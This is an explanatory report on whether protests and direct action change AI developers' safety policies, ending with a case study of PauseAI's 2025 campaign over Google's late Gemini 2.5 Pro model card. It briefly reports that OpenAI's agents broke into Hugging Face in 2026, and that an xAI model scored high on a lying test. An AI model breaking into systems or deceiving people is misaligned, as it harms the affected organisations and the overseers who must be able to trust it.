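# Effects of protest, sabotage and direct action against AI developers on their safety policies

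## What AI developers' safety policies are and how protest could change them

A small number of companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Much of what these companies do about the dangers of their models is based on rules they wrote themselves. Since 2023, people who think those rules are too weak, or who want the work to stop, have marched on the companies' offices, gone on hunger strike and blocked entrances. A few have made threats or committed arson. Others have organised against data centres, which house the computers that run the models.

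In this report, direct action means pressure applied outside courts, elections and negotiation. It covers marches, hunger strikes, blockades, strikes, boycotts, sabotage (deliberate damage to property or operations, meant to stop an activity or raise its cost), threats and violence. These acts have very little in common legally or morally.

### What a safety policy consists of

A developer's safety policy is what it has committed to do about the risks of its models. This includes written frameworks, public pledges, restrictions on use, and how the company tests and reports in practice.

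The central document is usually a safety framework, in which the developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. One example is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July 2026, which combines recommendations for the whole industry with a roadmap of safety goals and rules for periodic risk reports, including review by outsiders. Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, the company grades what a model can do in a given field, and a high enough grade triggers extra safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "Critical" grade if, given the right tools and access, it can discover weaknesses that nobody has yet reported in a wide range of hardened systems and turn them into working attacks, with no need for step-by-step human help. In *Path to Astra*, dated September 2026, OpenAI gave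 a model that grade for the first time and said that it required stronger safeguards.

A model card (some developers call it a system card) comes out with a particular model and describes its testing and risks. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro matters most for the history of protest. It came out in spring 2025, about a month after the model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover several models together. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, uses a chain of numbered claims, each with its own evidence, to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on aims nobody intended them to have.

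Use restrictions limit who may use a model, or for what. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to only a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Developers also write usage policies for all their customers, and some of the rules don't concern danger to people. Anthropic's latest revision, the first in over a year, forbids sustained and needless cruelty towards the company's models from 12 November 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*.

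A public pledge can be as informal as a paragraph in an essay. In autumn 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside examiners with roughly an employee's access. In November he reported that the company had begun working with them (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

The best-known collective pledge dates from May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul. The British government published it on 21 May as the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed at first, and the government had added more signatories by February 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has an entry of the same title (2024) that describes three expected outcomes, which are roughly that companies identify and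 manage the risks of their models, are accountable for doing so, and are open about how they do it. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, each signatory must publish a safety framework, evaluate its models before and during deployment, define explicit thresholds for "intolerable" risk, and not develop or deploy a model that exceeds them. The last promise applies only where safeguards cannot bring the risk back under the threshold, and each company sets its own thresholds.

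A developer faces no penalty for breaking such a promise and can sign one without changing much. Evidence on this comes from an earlier set of pledges, which sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public proof that each company had met each one by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

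Those figures measure disclosure as much as conduct. Wang and her colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its most valuable files. The 53% is therefore the share of promises for which an outsider could find the company's own evidence, not the share kept. Protesters and researchers who want to know whether a campaign has won anything face the same limit.

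### Four outcomes, and some responses that are none of them

"The company changed its policy" can mean several things, and a protest may achieve one without the others.

The easiest change for a developer to make is in its public statements. For example, an executive might start saying that a risk is serious, or that the industry should slow down, while the company's documents and conduct stay the same.

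A change in written policy is a change to the text of a framework, a usage policy or a formal commitment. Such changes are easy to verify, but developers revise these texts so often that it is also easy to read too much into them. Anthropic's framework went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July, and its August risk report lists new thresholds for two of the dangers the framework covers. A protest in almost any month of that year would have fallen shortly before or after a revision. Other events also prompt revisions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was redrafting the Preparedness Framework that August because its own agents had broken into a company that hosts AI models and because there were signs that Astra was nearing the Critical threshold.

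A change in practice is a change in what the company does, such as which tests it runs, how long it waits before release, or which outsiders it lets check its work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a wide range of practices, including sealed-off computing environments during research, tests and monitoring while staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse after release. A company can change its practice without making a new promise, but doing so usually costs money. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Outsiders mostly learn of such changes from the company itself. For instance, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record its own judgment that it met this goal in October 2026,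 about three months ahead of its target date.

A reversal happens when a company withdraws or weakens an earlier commitment. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 in February as a "voluntary framework". According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin holds that the new version abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Reversals matter for judging protest because a company can drop a concession a year later, once the protests have ended. They also mean that protesters sometimes fight to keep existing commitments rather than win new ones.

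A company under pressure may respond without changing its safety policy. It can spend more on security, or it can lobby. Mowshowitz discusses a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, though he does not link the bill to protest. A developer whose neighbours object to a data centre can offer them money or cheaper electricity. Some campaigners want exactly that, but it does not make the developer's models safer.

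### The protest groups

Three groups organise much of the protest aimed at the safety of the models themselves. PauseAI protests only lawfully. Its ultimate goal, according to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*, is a moratorium on frontier AI development until developers can ensure that advanced systems will be safe, but it also campaigns for smaller changes, such as a timetable for publishing test reports. Stop AI's members practise civil disobedience, breaking the law openly and without violence, for example by blocking an entrance. Stop the AI Race organises marches for a conditional pause, a promise by each developer to stop building more powerful models if the other leading developers stop too.

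### When a company gives in: Luders's cost model

Political scientist Joseph Luders used the American civil rights movement to explain why companies concede to protesters. His 2006 study examined how businesses responded to the movement, and his 2010 book also covered politicians and officials. He started from the targets of protest, whereas most earlier research had started from the movement's size and tactics.

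A firm targeted by protest weighs two costs. The disruption cost is what it expects to lose if it refuses the demand and the action continues, such as through lower sales, bad press or staff leaving. The concession cost is what it expects to lose by granting the demand. Luders (2010) argued in his *Conclusion* that firms generally concede when the disruption cost is larger than the concession cost and hold out when it is smaller.

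Luders also sorted targets into four types by whether each cost is high or low. The table follows the version in Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?*, which applies the model to Northern Ireland.

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out firmly |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

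Neither cost affects conformers much, so they do what those around them do. An AI developer in that position would publish a safety report if its rivals published theirs, and a protest outside its own office would have little influence on the decision.

The demand matters as much as the protest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer expects a year-long campaign to cost it $3 million in staff time, lost recruits and a delayed contract if it does not give in.

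| Demand (all figures invented) | Disruption cost | Concession cost | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a test report | $3 million | $1 million | Concede |
| Stop training new models | $3 million | $2 billion | Refuse |

The firm and the protest are the same in both rows. By this arithmetic, the campaign would have to cost the company more than 660 times as much to win the larger demand. Turner and De Fazio note that Luders insisted that a movement has separate goals and that the costs have to be worked out for each one.

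A developer might promise to pause if its rivals do, even if it would refuse to pause alone. Suppose that stopping would cost the same developer only $400 million if its rivals stopped too, since customers would have nowhere else to go. That is still far more than $3 million, but the marchers want a promise, which costs the company money only if its rivals stop. If the company puts the chance of that at one in 200, the expected cost of promising is $2 million, and it should promise. But the promise might be worth little, because the company doubts it will ever have to act on it. Commitments that a company can later withdraw without penalty are also worth less.

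People can loudly oppose a demand even when its concession cost is low. In *The Calculus of Compromise*, another chapter of the 2010 book, Luders argued that most white southerners preferred segregation but that few drew large benefits from segregated schools or lunch counters. They therefore lost little by giving these up, and organised resistance was often weaker than opinion alone would have suggested. A developer that objects strongly to a demand in public might likewise lose little by granting it.

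The model's weakness is that it assumes targets act on calculation. Turner and De Fazio tested it on the government of Northern Ireland in 1968, after police had charged at civil rights marchers in Derry in front of a television crew. The government as a whole behaved much as the model predicts for a vacillator. It offered a five-point reform plan that covered housing and complaints but withheld full voting rights in local elections, one of the movement's main demands. The plan also split the movement, with moderates calling a truce while radicals kept marching. William Craig, the minister in charge of policing, did not fit the model. He stood to lose heavily whether he gave in or resisted, so the model predicts that he would waver. Instead he resisted throughout, lost his cabinet post over it and went on resisting for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model must also count what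 a target would lose emotionally and ideologically by giving in.

That objection probably has more force for AI developers than for a department store in the 1960s. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop it first and partly because he believes safe AI is possible. Those are convictions as well as commercial interests, and estimates of lost revenue don't capture them. Conviction could be added to the concession cost, but if researchers can choose its size after seeing what the company did, the model can explain any outcome. Luders and his critics could check their estimates against internal documents and interviews. Comparable documents from inside AI companies are scarce, so the cost estimates for most of the AI cases are informed guesses.

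### How the pressure reaches a developer

A street protest by a few dozen people costs a company almost nothing directly. It affects the company indirectly, through six main channels: reputation, staff, customers, investors, legislators and the cost of physical disruption.

Reputation often works through the others, since bad press hurts most when a recruit or a client reads it. Amodei writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is one chief executive's recollection, it flatters his own firm, he names neither the companies nor the practices, and it concerns job offers rather than protest. Still, it is plausible that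 a few people with rare skills can impose a higher disruption cost than a large crowd can. If so, protest should do more by persuading engineers than by persuading passers-by.

Investors matter more as developers turn to the stock market. Anthropic has filed the prospectus required for a public sale of shares, according to Mowshowitz. A listed company's share price can fall the day after a protest.

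If a protest helps to produce a law, the developer has to comply even if it would not have chosen to concede. Companies said they would follow the White House pledges until regulation on the same issues came into force. The threat of a law can also lead a developer to concede voluntarily before one passes, because conceding looks like the better option.

Blockades and sabotage impose physical costs on a company through repairs, delays and lost working days. These tactics appeal to those who use them because the company bears the costs whether or not anyone sympathises with the cause. However, a company can reduce physical costs more readily than other kinds by paying for security without changing its safety policy.

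## How to test whether an action changed a policy

Luders's model predicts when a company should give in, but it can't show that a particular company gave in to a particular protest. A developer that publishes a stricter safety framework a month after a march may have been responding to the march, a new law or a rival, or may have planned the revision a year earlier. To choose between such explanations, social scientists define the demand, collect the documents, code the changes, list the rival explanations, find a comparison and then look for evidence of the company's reasons. The order matters because someone who already knows the outcome can easily pick a definition or comparison that suits it.

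### Fixing the demand and its date

The researcher first writes down what the protesters asked for, whom they asked and on what day. Suppose that on 1 March a group gathers outside a developer's office and demands that it publish a test report on the day it releases each new model. The researcher then checks whether that developer publishes a report on release day. If the developer instead doubles its payments to outsiders who find flaws in its models, that may be an improvement, but it doesn't count because the group didn't ask for it.

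It is also safer to date a campaign from its first public demand than from the day of the march. Groups often announce a campaign weeks before they march, and a company may react to the announcement. A researcher who counts from the march would then record the company's response as coming before the campaign began.

### Collecting every version

Next the researcher needs a dated copy of each version of the policy, from well before the protest to well after it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps such an archive for safety frameworks. Its *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4. Most are dated only to the month, and versions 3.1 and 3.2 both appear under April 2026. A researcher could use the list to count revisions, but couldn't tell from it whether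 either of those two came before or after a march in mid-April.

Developers change their customer terms with less publicity. Open Terms Archive checks 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day, so it can date a change in a usage policy to within about half a day. These checks began on 11 November 2025, too late for most of that year's protests.

The simplest outcome to check is whether a company has a safety framework at all. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that did. At about the same time, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework.

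An archive of documents can't show whether a company follows them. Outsiders can check some conduct directly by testing the models repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400 social issues to track which topics models from OpenAI and DeepSeek refused to write about. It found evidence of policy changes, including some that the companies had not announced. The method works for refusals because any user can see them, but it would not reveal that a developer had stopped testing for biological weapons risks before release.

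To check whether a company kept its promises, a researcher has to compare them with what it later published. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, did this for the sixteen original Seoul signatories and found that companies had fallen short. It now records policy changes and violations on a dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher describes one entry on xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. A researcher who had read only the framework would have recorded a stronger policy that month.

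### Coding the changes

Two people then separately compare each version with the previous one and mark whether each change strengthens the policy, weakens it or does neither. Ideally, neither person knows when the protest took place.

Coders should score each clause of a policy separately rather than give the whole document one score. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy added periodic risk reports but dropped the promise to pause, so a single score would depend on which change the coder cared about more. If protesters had demanded that Anthropic keep its promise to pause, only the change to that promise would be relevant to whether they succeeded.

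The scoring of the White House pledges gives an idea of how far two careful readers agree. Two members of the team worked independently, and Wang and colleagues report that they agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, before the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Some of that agreement is luck. If both scorers awarded a point about 53% of the time, as the final average suggests, they would have agreed on half the decisions by guessing. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

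kappa = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

That level of agreement is only moderate, and it comes from yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. Safety frameworks have the same problem. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework appeared to require, and defended the release by calling the wording "ambiguous". According to Gallagher, two outside critics found the same passage clear.

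A researcher might prefer to use existing grades. The broadest set is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results. It kept 35 indicators from the previous edition so that readers could compare the two editions.

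The index is useful for spotting broad changes but poor for dating them. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition on 2 December, seven months before the current one, and many protests could take place in that time. Averages can also hide reversals. Anthropic received a C+ overall in both editions, although the Future of Life Institute counts it among four companies that weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The scores also partly reflect cooperation with the institute, since one indicator is whether a company answered its survey. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that five of the nine did.

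The White House scores describe only one date, the end of 2024. They can serve as a starting point, but they can't show change until someone repeats the scoring.

### Rival explanations

After coding the policy changes, the researcher lists everything other than the action that could have caused them. New laws belong near the top of the list. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act, places similar duties on its signatories.

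| Date | Legal event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models begin |
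| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |

A policy change in the months before one of these legal deadlines is weak evidence that a protest worked. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher says it designed specifically to satisfy the law. Protesters who had picketed Anthropic that December could have claimed credit for the document within weeks. Gallagher also considers it much thinner than the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so coders might not have counted it as a gain. Other companies faced the same deadlines, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European dates approached.

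A researcher can test each rival explanation by checking what else should be true if it is correct. If a law caused the change, other companies under the same law should have changed their policies too, the new text should follow the law's wording, and the company should have made the change by the legal deadline. If a safety incident caused it, such as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, the new rules should address that kind of failure. A company may also have to revise its policy for a more capable model.

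A law is a rival explanation only if the protest had no part in passing it. If legislators acted because of the protest, then the protest affected the company through the law, and the researcher has to ask the same questions about the legislature.

Coincidence belongs on the list as well. If a developer revises its policies λ times a year at random moments, the chance of at least one revision in the d days after a protest is

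P = 1 − exp(−λ × d / 365)

If a developer revises its policy four times a year on average, at times unrelated to protests, the probability of at least one revision in the 60 days after a protest is 1 − exp(−4 × 60/365), or about 48%.

The actual rate for Anthropic's framework is close to that. It had eight revisions in the 34 months to July 2026, or 2.8 a year, which gives 37%. Five of those came in the last twelve months, and that rate gives 56%. The formula also assumes that revisions are evenly spread, but there were none between May 2025 and February 2026, and then five in about five months. Because of this timing, a protest in September 2025 would have looked like a failure and one in April 2026 like a success, regardless of their actual effects.

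A coincidental match is more likely if protesters can claim any developer's change as their own. If seven developers each make four revisions a year independently, the chance that at least one revises its policy in a given 60-day period is 99%. This is the practical reason for naming the target in advance.

### Choosing a comparison

The best guide to what a developer would have done without the protest is what similar developers did without one. Difference-in-differences uses them to remove whatever affected everybody:

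effect = (target after − target before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose a researcher scores seven developers on ten safety policy items, and protesters target one of the developers. The scores here are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted developer | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Average of the six others | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Difference | | | +1 |

The targeted developer gained three items, but developers that faced no protests gained two on average, so only one item is left to explain. The protest may explain it, or something else that happened only to the targeted developer.

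The calculation can also indicate that a protest worked when the developer's policy seems unchanged. In the Future of Life Institute's summer index, overall grades fell at four of the eight companies that it had also graded in winter, and rose at one. A developer whose grade stayed the same therefore did better than most of the others. If protesters had been asking that developer to keep its commitments, their protest might be why its grade did not fall.

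This method assumes that, without the protest, the target would have changed its policies in step with the other companies. That assumption fails if the comparison companies are poorly chosen. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members at the end of 2024 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Wang and colleagues found that these six averaged 74.4% on the White House pledges, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. A researcher studying a protest at Google should therefore compare Google with OpenAI or Microsoft, not with Apple. Companies that signed the EU code are also a doubtful comparison for one that didn't.

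The assumption also fails if other developers respond to the protest. A company that sees protesters outside a rival may publish its own report to avoid being targeted. Its score then rises because of the protest, and the formula subtracts that rise from the estimate. If a campaign makes the same demand of every leading developer at once, as supporters of a conditional pause do, there is no unaffected developer to use as a comparison.

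Even a good comparison group is tiny, so a researcher can use a permutation test to estimate how often a gap this large would appear if the protest had made no difference. The researcher treats each developer in turn as the target, recalculates the gap between its change and the average change of the others, and counts the gaps at least as large as the real one. Suppose the target gained 3 points and the six others gained 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, an average of 2. Two of the others gained at least as much as the target, so three of the seven gaps, counting the real one, are large enough. That share is the p-value, 3/7 or about 0.43, which is no evidence of an effect.

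Even if the target had gained more than every other developer, the p-value would have been 1/7, or about 0.14. That is the lowest possible value with seven developers and one target, and it is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Reaching 0.05 with one target would take 20 comparable developers, and there aren't 20. If protesters had targeted two of the seven and those two had improved most, the p-value would have been 1/21, or just under 0.05. But the test assumes that protesters choose targets at random, when they choose them for a reason and may well pick companies they expect to give way.

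### Share prices

Researchers have measured the effect of boycotts on consumer brands with an event study, which makes a similar comparison for share prices. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, usually from several months of trading before the event, and then compute the abnormal return on the day:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the company's return that day, and M is the market's. β measures how strongly the shares usually follow the market, and α is their average return on a day when the market doesn't move. If the market falls 1%, β is 1.2 and α is zero, the shares should fall 1.2%. If they fall 3% instead, the abnormal return is −1.8%.

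Whether a 1.8% abnormal drop in the shares means anything depends on how much their abnormal returns normally vary. If the standard deviation is 1.5%, a drop at least that large happens by chance on more than one day in ten. Adding up the returns over several days captures slower reactions but also the effects of more unrelated news.

The method is of limited use for studying AI developers. Google's parent company and Meta have long trading records, but their share prices depend far more on advertising than on the wording of a safety framework. A company that has only filed to sell shares, such as Anthropic, has no past prices from which to estimate α and β. A fall in the share price is evidence about the disruption cost, because it shows that investors expect the protest to cost the company money, but the researcher still has to find out whether the policy changed.

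### Evidence of the company's reasons

Because there are so few AI developers, researchers rely largely on process tracing, the search for evidence of how a decision was made inside the organisation. Useful sources include minutes, dated drafts, court records and interviews with people involved in the decision. If a draft from before the campaign already contains the new rule, that is strong evidence that the protest did not cause it, though the protest may still have hurried its publication.

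Researchers can use Bayes' rule to judge how much a piece of evidence should change their belief that a protest affected a policy. They multiply the prior odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the protest mattered than if it didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher starts with a 20% belief that the protest mattered, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that an internal memo citing the protest as a reason would turn up 30% of the time if the protest mattered and 2% of the time if it didn't. Finding such a memo multiplies the odds by 15 and raises the belief to 79%. Finding none lowers it only to 15%, because most companies that yielded to a protest would leave no such memo where an outsider could see it.

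Gallagher reports two public explanations for the weaker promise in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and both cite commercial competition. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said competitors were "blazing ahead". These explanations are fairly credible because admitting to commercial pressure doesn't flatter a company that presents itself as careful. A company's claim that it had always intended to publish its test reports would deserve less trust because it would flatter the company. But companies also have good reason not to credit protesters, since doing so would encourage more protests.

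### A study of 43 disputes

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a FAccT conference paper by Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a general study of how organisations respond to pressure over AI. The researchers gathered 87 candidate cases from a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and the press. They kept those in which identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, which excluded manifestos and online arguments. They stopped when further cases added nothing to their categories, which left them with 43. One author coded all 43, and two others each coded half and compared results. They disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and resolved the disagreements by finding more evidence.

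Pi and colleagues sorted the organisations' responses into six types:

- denying responsibility, as when Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity
- denying the harm or playing it down
- restricting who may challenge the organisation, and where
- defending the system as the right choice
- withholding information, for example as a trade secret
- conceding a little, or late

Delays in carrying out a concession matter most when deciding the date a policy changed. In 2017 Idaho settled a lawsuit by agreeing to replace the formula that set disabled people's care budgets. It still had not finished replacing the formula in 2026, even after a court held it in contempt. A researcher who stopped following the case at the settlement would have recorded a complete victory.

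Pi and colleagues also distinguished four levels of outcome: individuals may get compensation or have a decision corrected, the organisation may repair or withdraw the system, policy or law may change more widely, or little or nothing may happen. Nearly everything that safety protesters demand of a developer is a wider policy change. Pi and colleagues found that this level needs the most conditions at once, including sustained pressure from several groups and a favourable political climate.

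The study's most relevant finding is that three demands had little effect despite plenty of support and publicity. Campaigners opposed facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, Google employees opposed a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and the signatories of a 2023 open letter asked for a pause in the largest AI experiments. In each case, most of the harm lay in the future and the demand threatened one of the organisation's top priorities. By contrast, four disputes over immediate harms ended within the year, and in each a cheap alternative was available. In one, the British government dropped an algorithm that had marked down school-leavers' exam grades. The study also lists a hunger strike against Anthropic, which had a symbolic outcome or none.

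This pattern fits Luders's account of concession costs, and it is discouraging for anyone who wants a developer to stop training models. But it comes from only three cases. In all three, the harm had not yet happened and the demand was expensive to meet, so comparing them can't show which obstacle mattered more.

Selection bias is the larger problem. Pi and colleagues worked from public sources, which they acknowledge favour high-profile disputes. Suppose 20 of 100 campaigns succeed, and the press reports 16 of the successes and 16 of the 80 failures. Someone who reads the press will find 32 campaigns and conclude that half of all campaigns succeed. Public sources can also understate the success rate if companies make concessions that nobody outside hears about.

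The 43 cases look unusual. The study coded 16 of them, or 37%, as ending with the organisation abandoning the disputed system or practice. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 reported AI incidents, mostly by using a language model to classify the reports. It found that the company discontinued a product or feature in 4% of incidents, and the people responsible made some statement in 51%. The 37% and 4% figures measure slightly different things, and many of the 1,060 incidents involved no organised campaign, so pressure may account for part of the gap. Some of the gap must come from how the 43 cases were found, since one source was research on systems that organisations had already dropped. The study therefore can't show how often pressure on AI organisations works. It also can't show in how many of the 16 cases the organisation would have dropped the system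 or practice anyway, because it has no comparison group of similar, uncontested systems.

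## Google's missing safety report and the protests of 2025

PauseAI's 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind is the easiest of the AI cases to test in this way. PauseAI named one company and made three small demands in writing, and its British branch repeated them two months later. All three concerned how Google reports its safety tests, so most of the evidence is public and dated.

### A late model card

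Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Fortune also asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, government bodies that test advanced models, had evaluated it. Google did not answer, although it had given the UK institute earlier generations of Gemini.

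On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". She said Google releases such versions in a limited way to collect feedback, and publishes a card when the model goes into production. But as TIME later pointed out, Google had offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, days before she spoke.

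Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. The card gave the results of some automated content checks. It also listed dangerous-capability tests among the evaluations Google had run, but gave no results for them and did not mention outside testers. In the card, Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities, "coming soon", and a full technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available.

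Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the documentation "meager". He suspected that Google had either released the model before finishing testing or was withholding results until the full release. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments.

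On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included test results for dangerous capabilities and mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. In an update dated 9 May, Google reported that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the level at which it thinks a model would pose a significant risk without extra safeguards.

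The May version also shows why the testers' identity mattered. Google's staff did not run open-ended assessments of chemical risks. The outside testers covered chemistry, but Google published only its internal results in that part of the card. Readers could not learn what the outside testers had found about chemical weapons, or judge whether they were competent to assess them.

Google published a longer technical report in late June. *Gemini 2.5* describes "arms-length" evaluations, which Google employees carry out separately from the team that builds the model. PauseAI complained in a background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, that Google still had not named the external testers or disclosed whether governments were involved.

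### The protest and the letter

PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. The group expected more than 100 people, according to Foot, in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, and PauseAI had 100 registrations on its sign-up page. On its page about the protest, PauseAI made three demands of Google DeepMind:

1. Define deployment so that it covers every model that is "publicly accessible".
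2. Commit to "a specific timeline" for publishing safety reports on all future models.
3. State for each model "which government agencies and independent third-parties are involved in testing", and exactly when they test it.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* argued that Google had explicitly violated Seoul commitment VIII, under which companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risk. It claimed only that Google had violated the spirit of commitment I, which covers assessing risks before deployment and considering external evaluations "as appropriate".

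PauseAI was right to separate the two commitments. Google had promised to explain the role of governments and then did not answer when a journalist asked about it. Commitment I is harder to use against the company, because Google said that it had tested the model before release, the phrase "as appropriate" leaves it plenty of discretion, and the commitment does not require publication on release day. PauseAI's sign-up page at first described the pledge as a promise to test models with independent evaluators before release. The group later added the qualification.

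The second stage of the campaign was PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive that was published on 29 August and made the same three demands. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their members of parliament to ask for signatures. Sixty parliamentarians had signed by publication, including Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and the list later grew to 63. This support was wide, but far from a majority that could pass a law. Of the 63 signatories, 14 sit in the House of Commons, 22 in the House of Lords, and 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

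A letter from politicians is closer to lobbying than to direct action. If Google responded to the letter rather than the protest, the case is only indirect evidence that protest works. PauseAI used the same volunteers and demands for both, so the June protest may still have helped by attracting members and giving the group a story to tell politicians.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because it was nearby (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London). If so, PauseAI's choice was not based on expecting the company to give way.

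### Google's reply

On the day the letter appeared, a Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models underwent checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The company named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as three of the other testers. It also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK institute (AISI) only after releasing the model on 25 March.

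If the institute had no access to the model before release, it could not have warned Google about a danger before hundreds of millions of people could use it. This made Google look worse than its silence had, but it isn't necessarily a breach of the Seoul commitments. Nolan and Kahn explained that the pledge to share fuller information with governments concerns the country where a company is based, which for Google is the United States.

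Google did not promise a timetable or a new definition of deployment in that reply or in its statement to Fortune, which *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported the same day. So in August Google left two of the three demands unanswered. That month it partly met the third demand, for one model, by naming testers, but it gave almost no dates.

### What came before the protest and what came after

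Google had published the first card, the dangerous-capability report, the mention of external testers and the longer technical report before the protest outside its office on 30 June. PauseAI wrote that Google had acted "under pressure" in April, which may be true, but the pressure came from journalists and policy experts. Google had also already promised the dangerous-capability report and the technical report in the card of 16 April.

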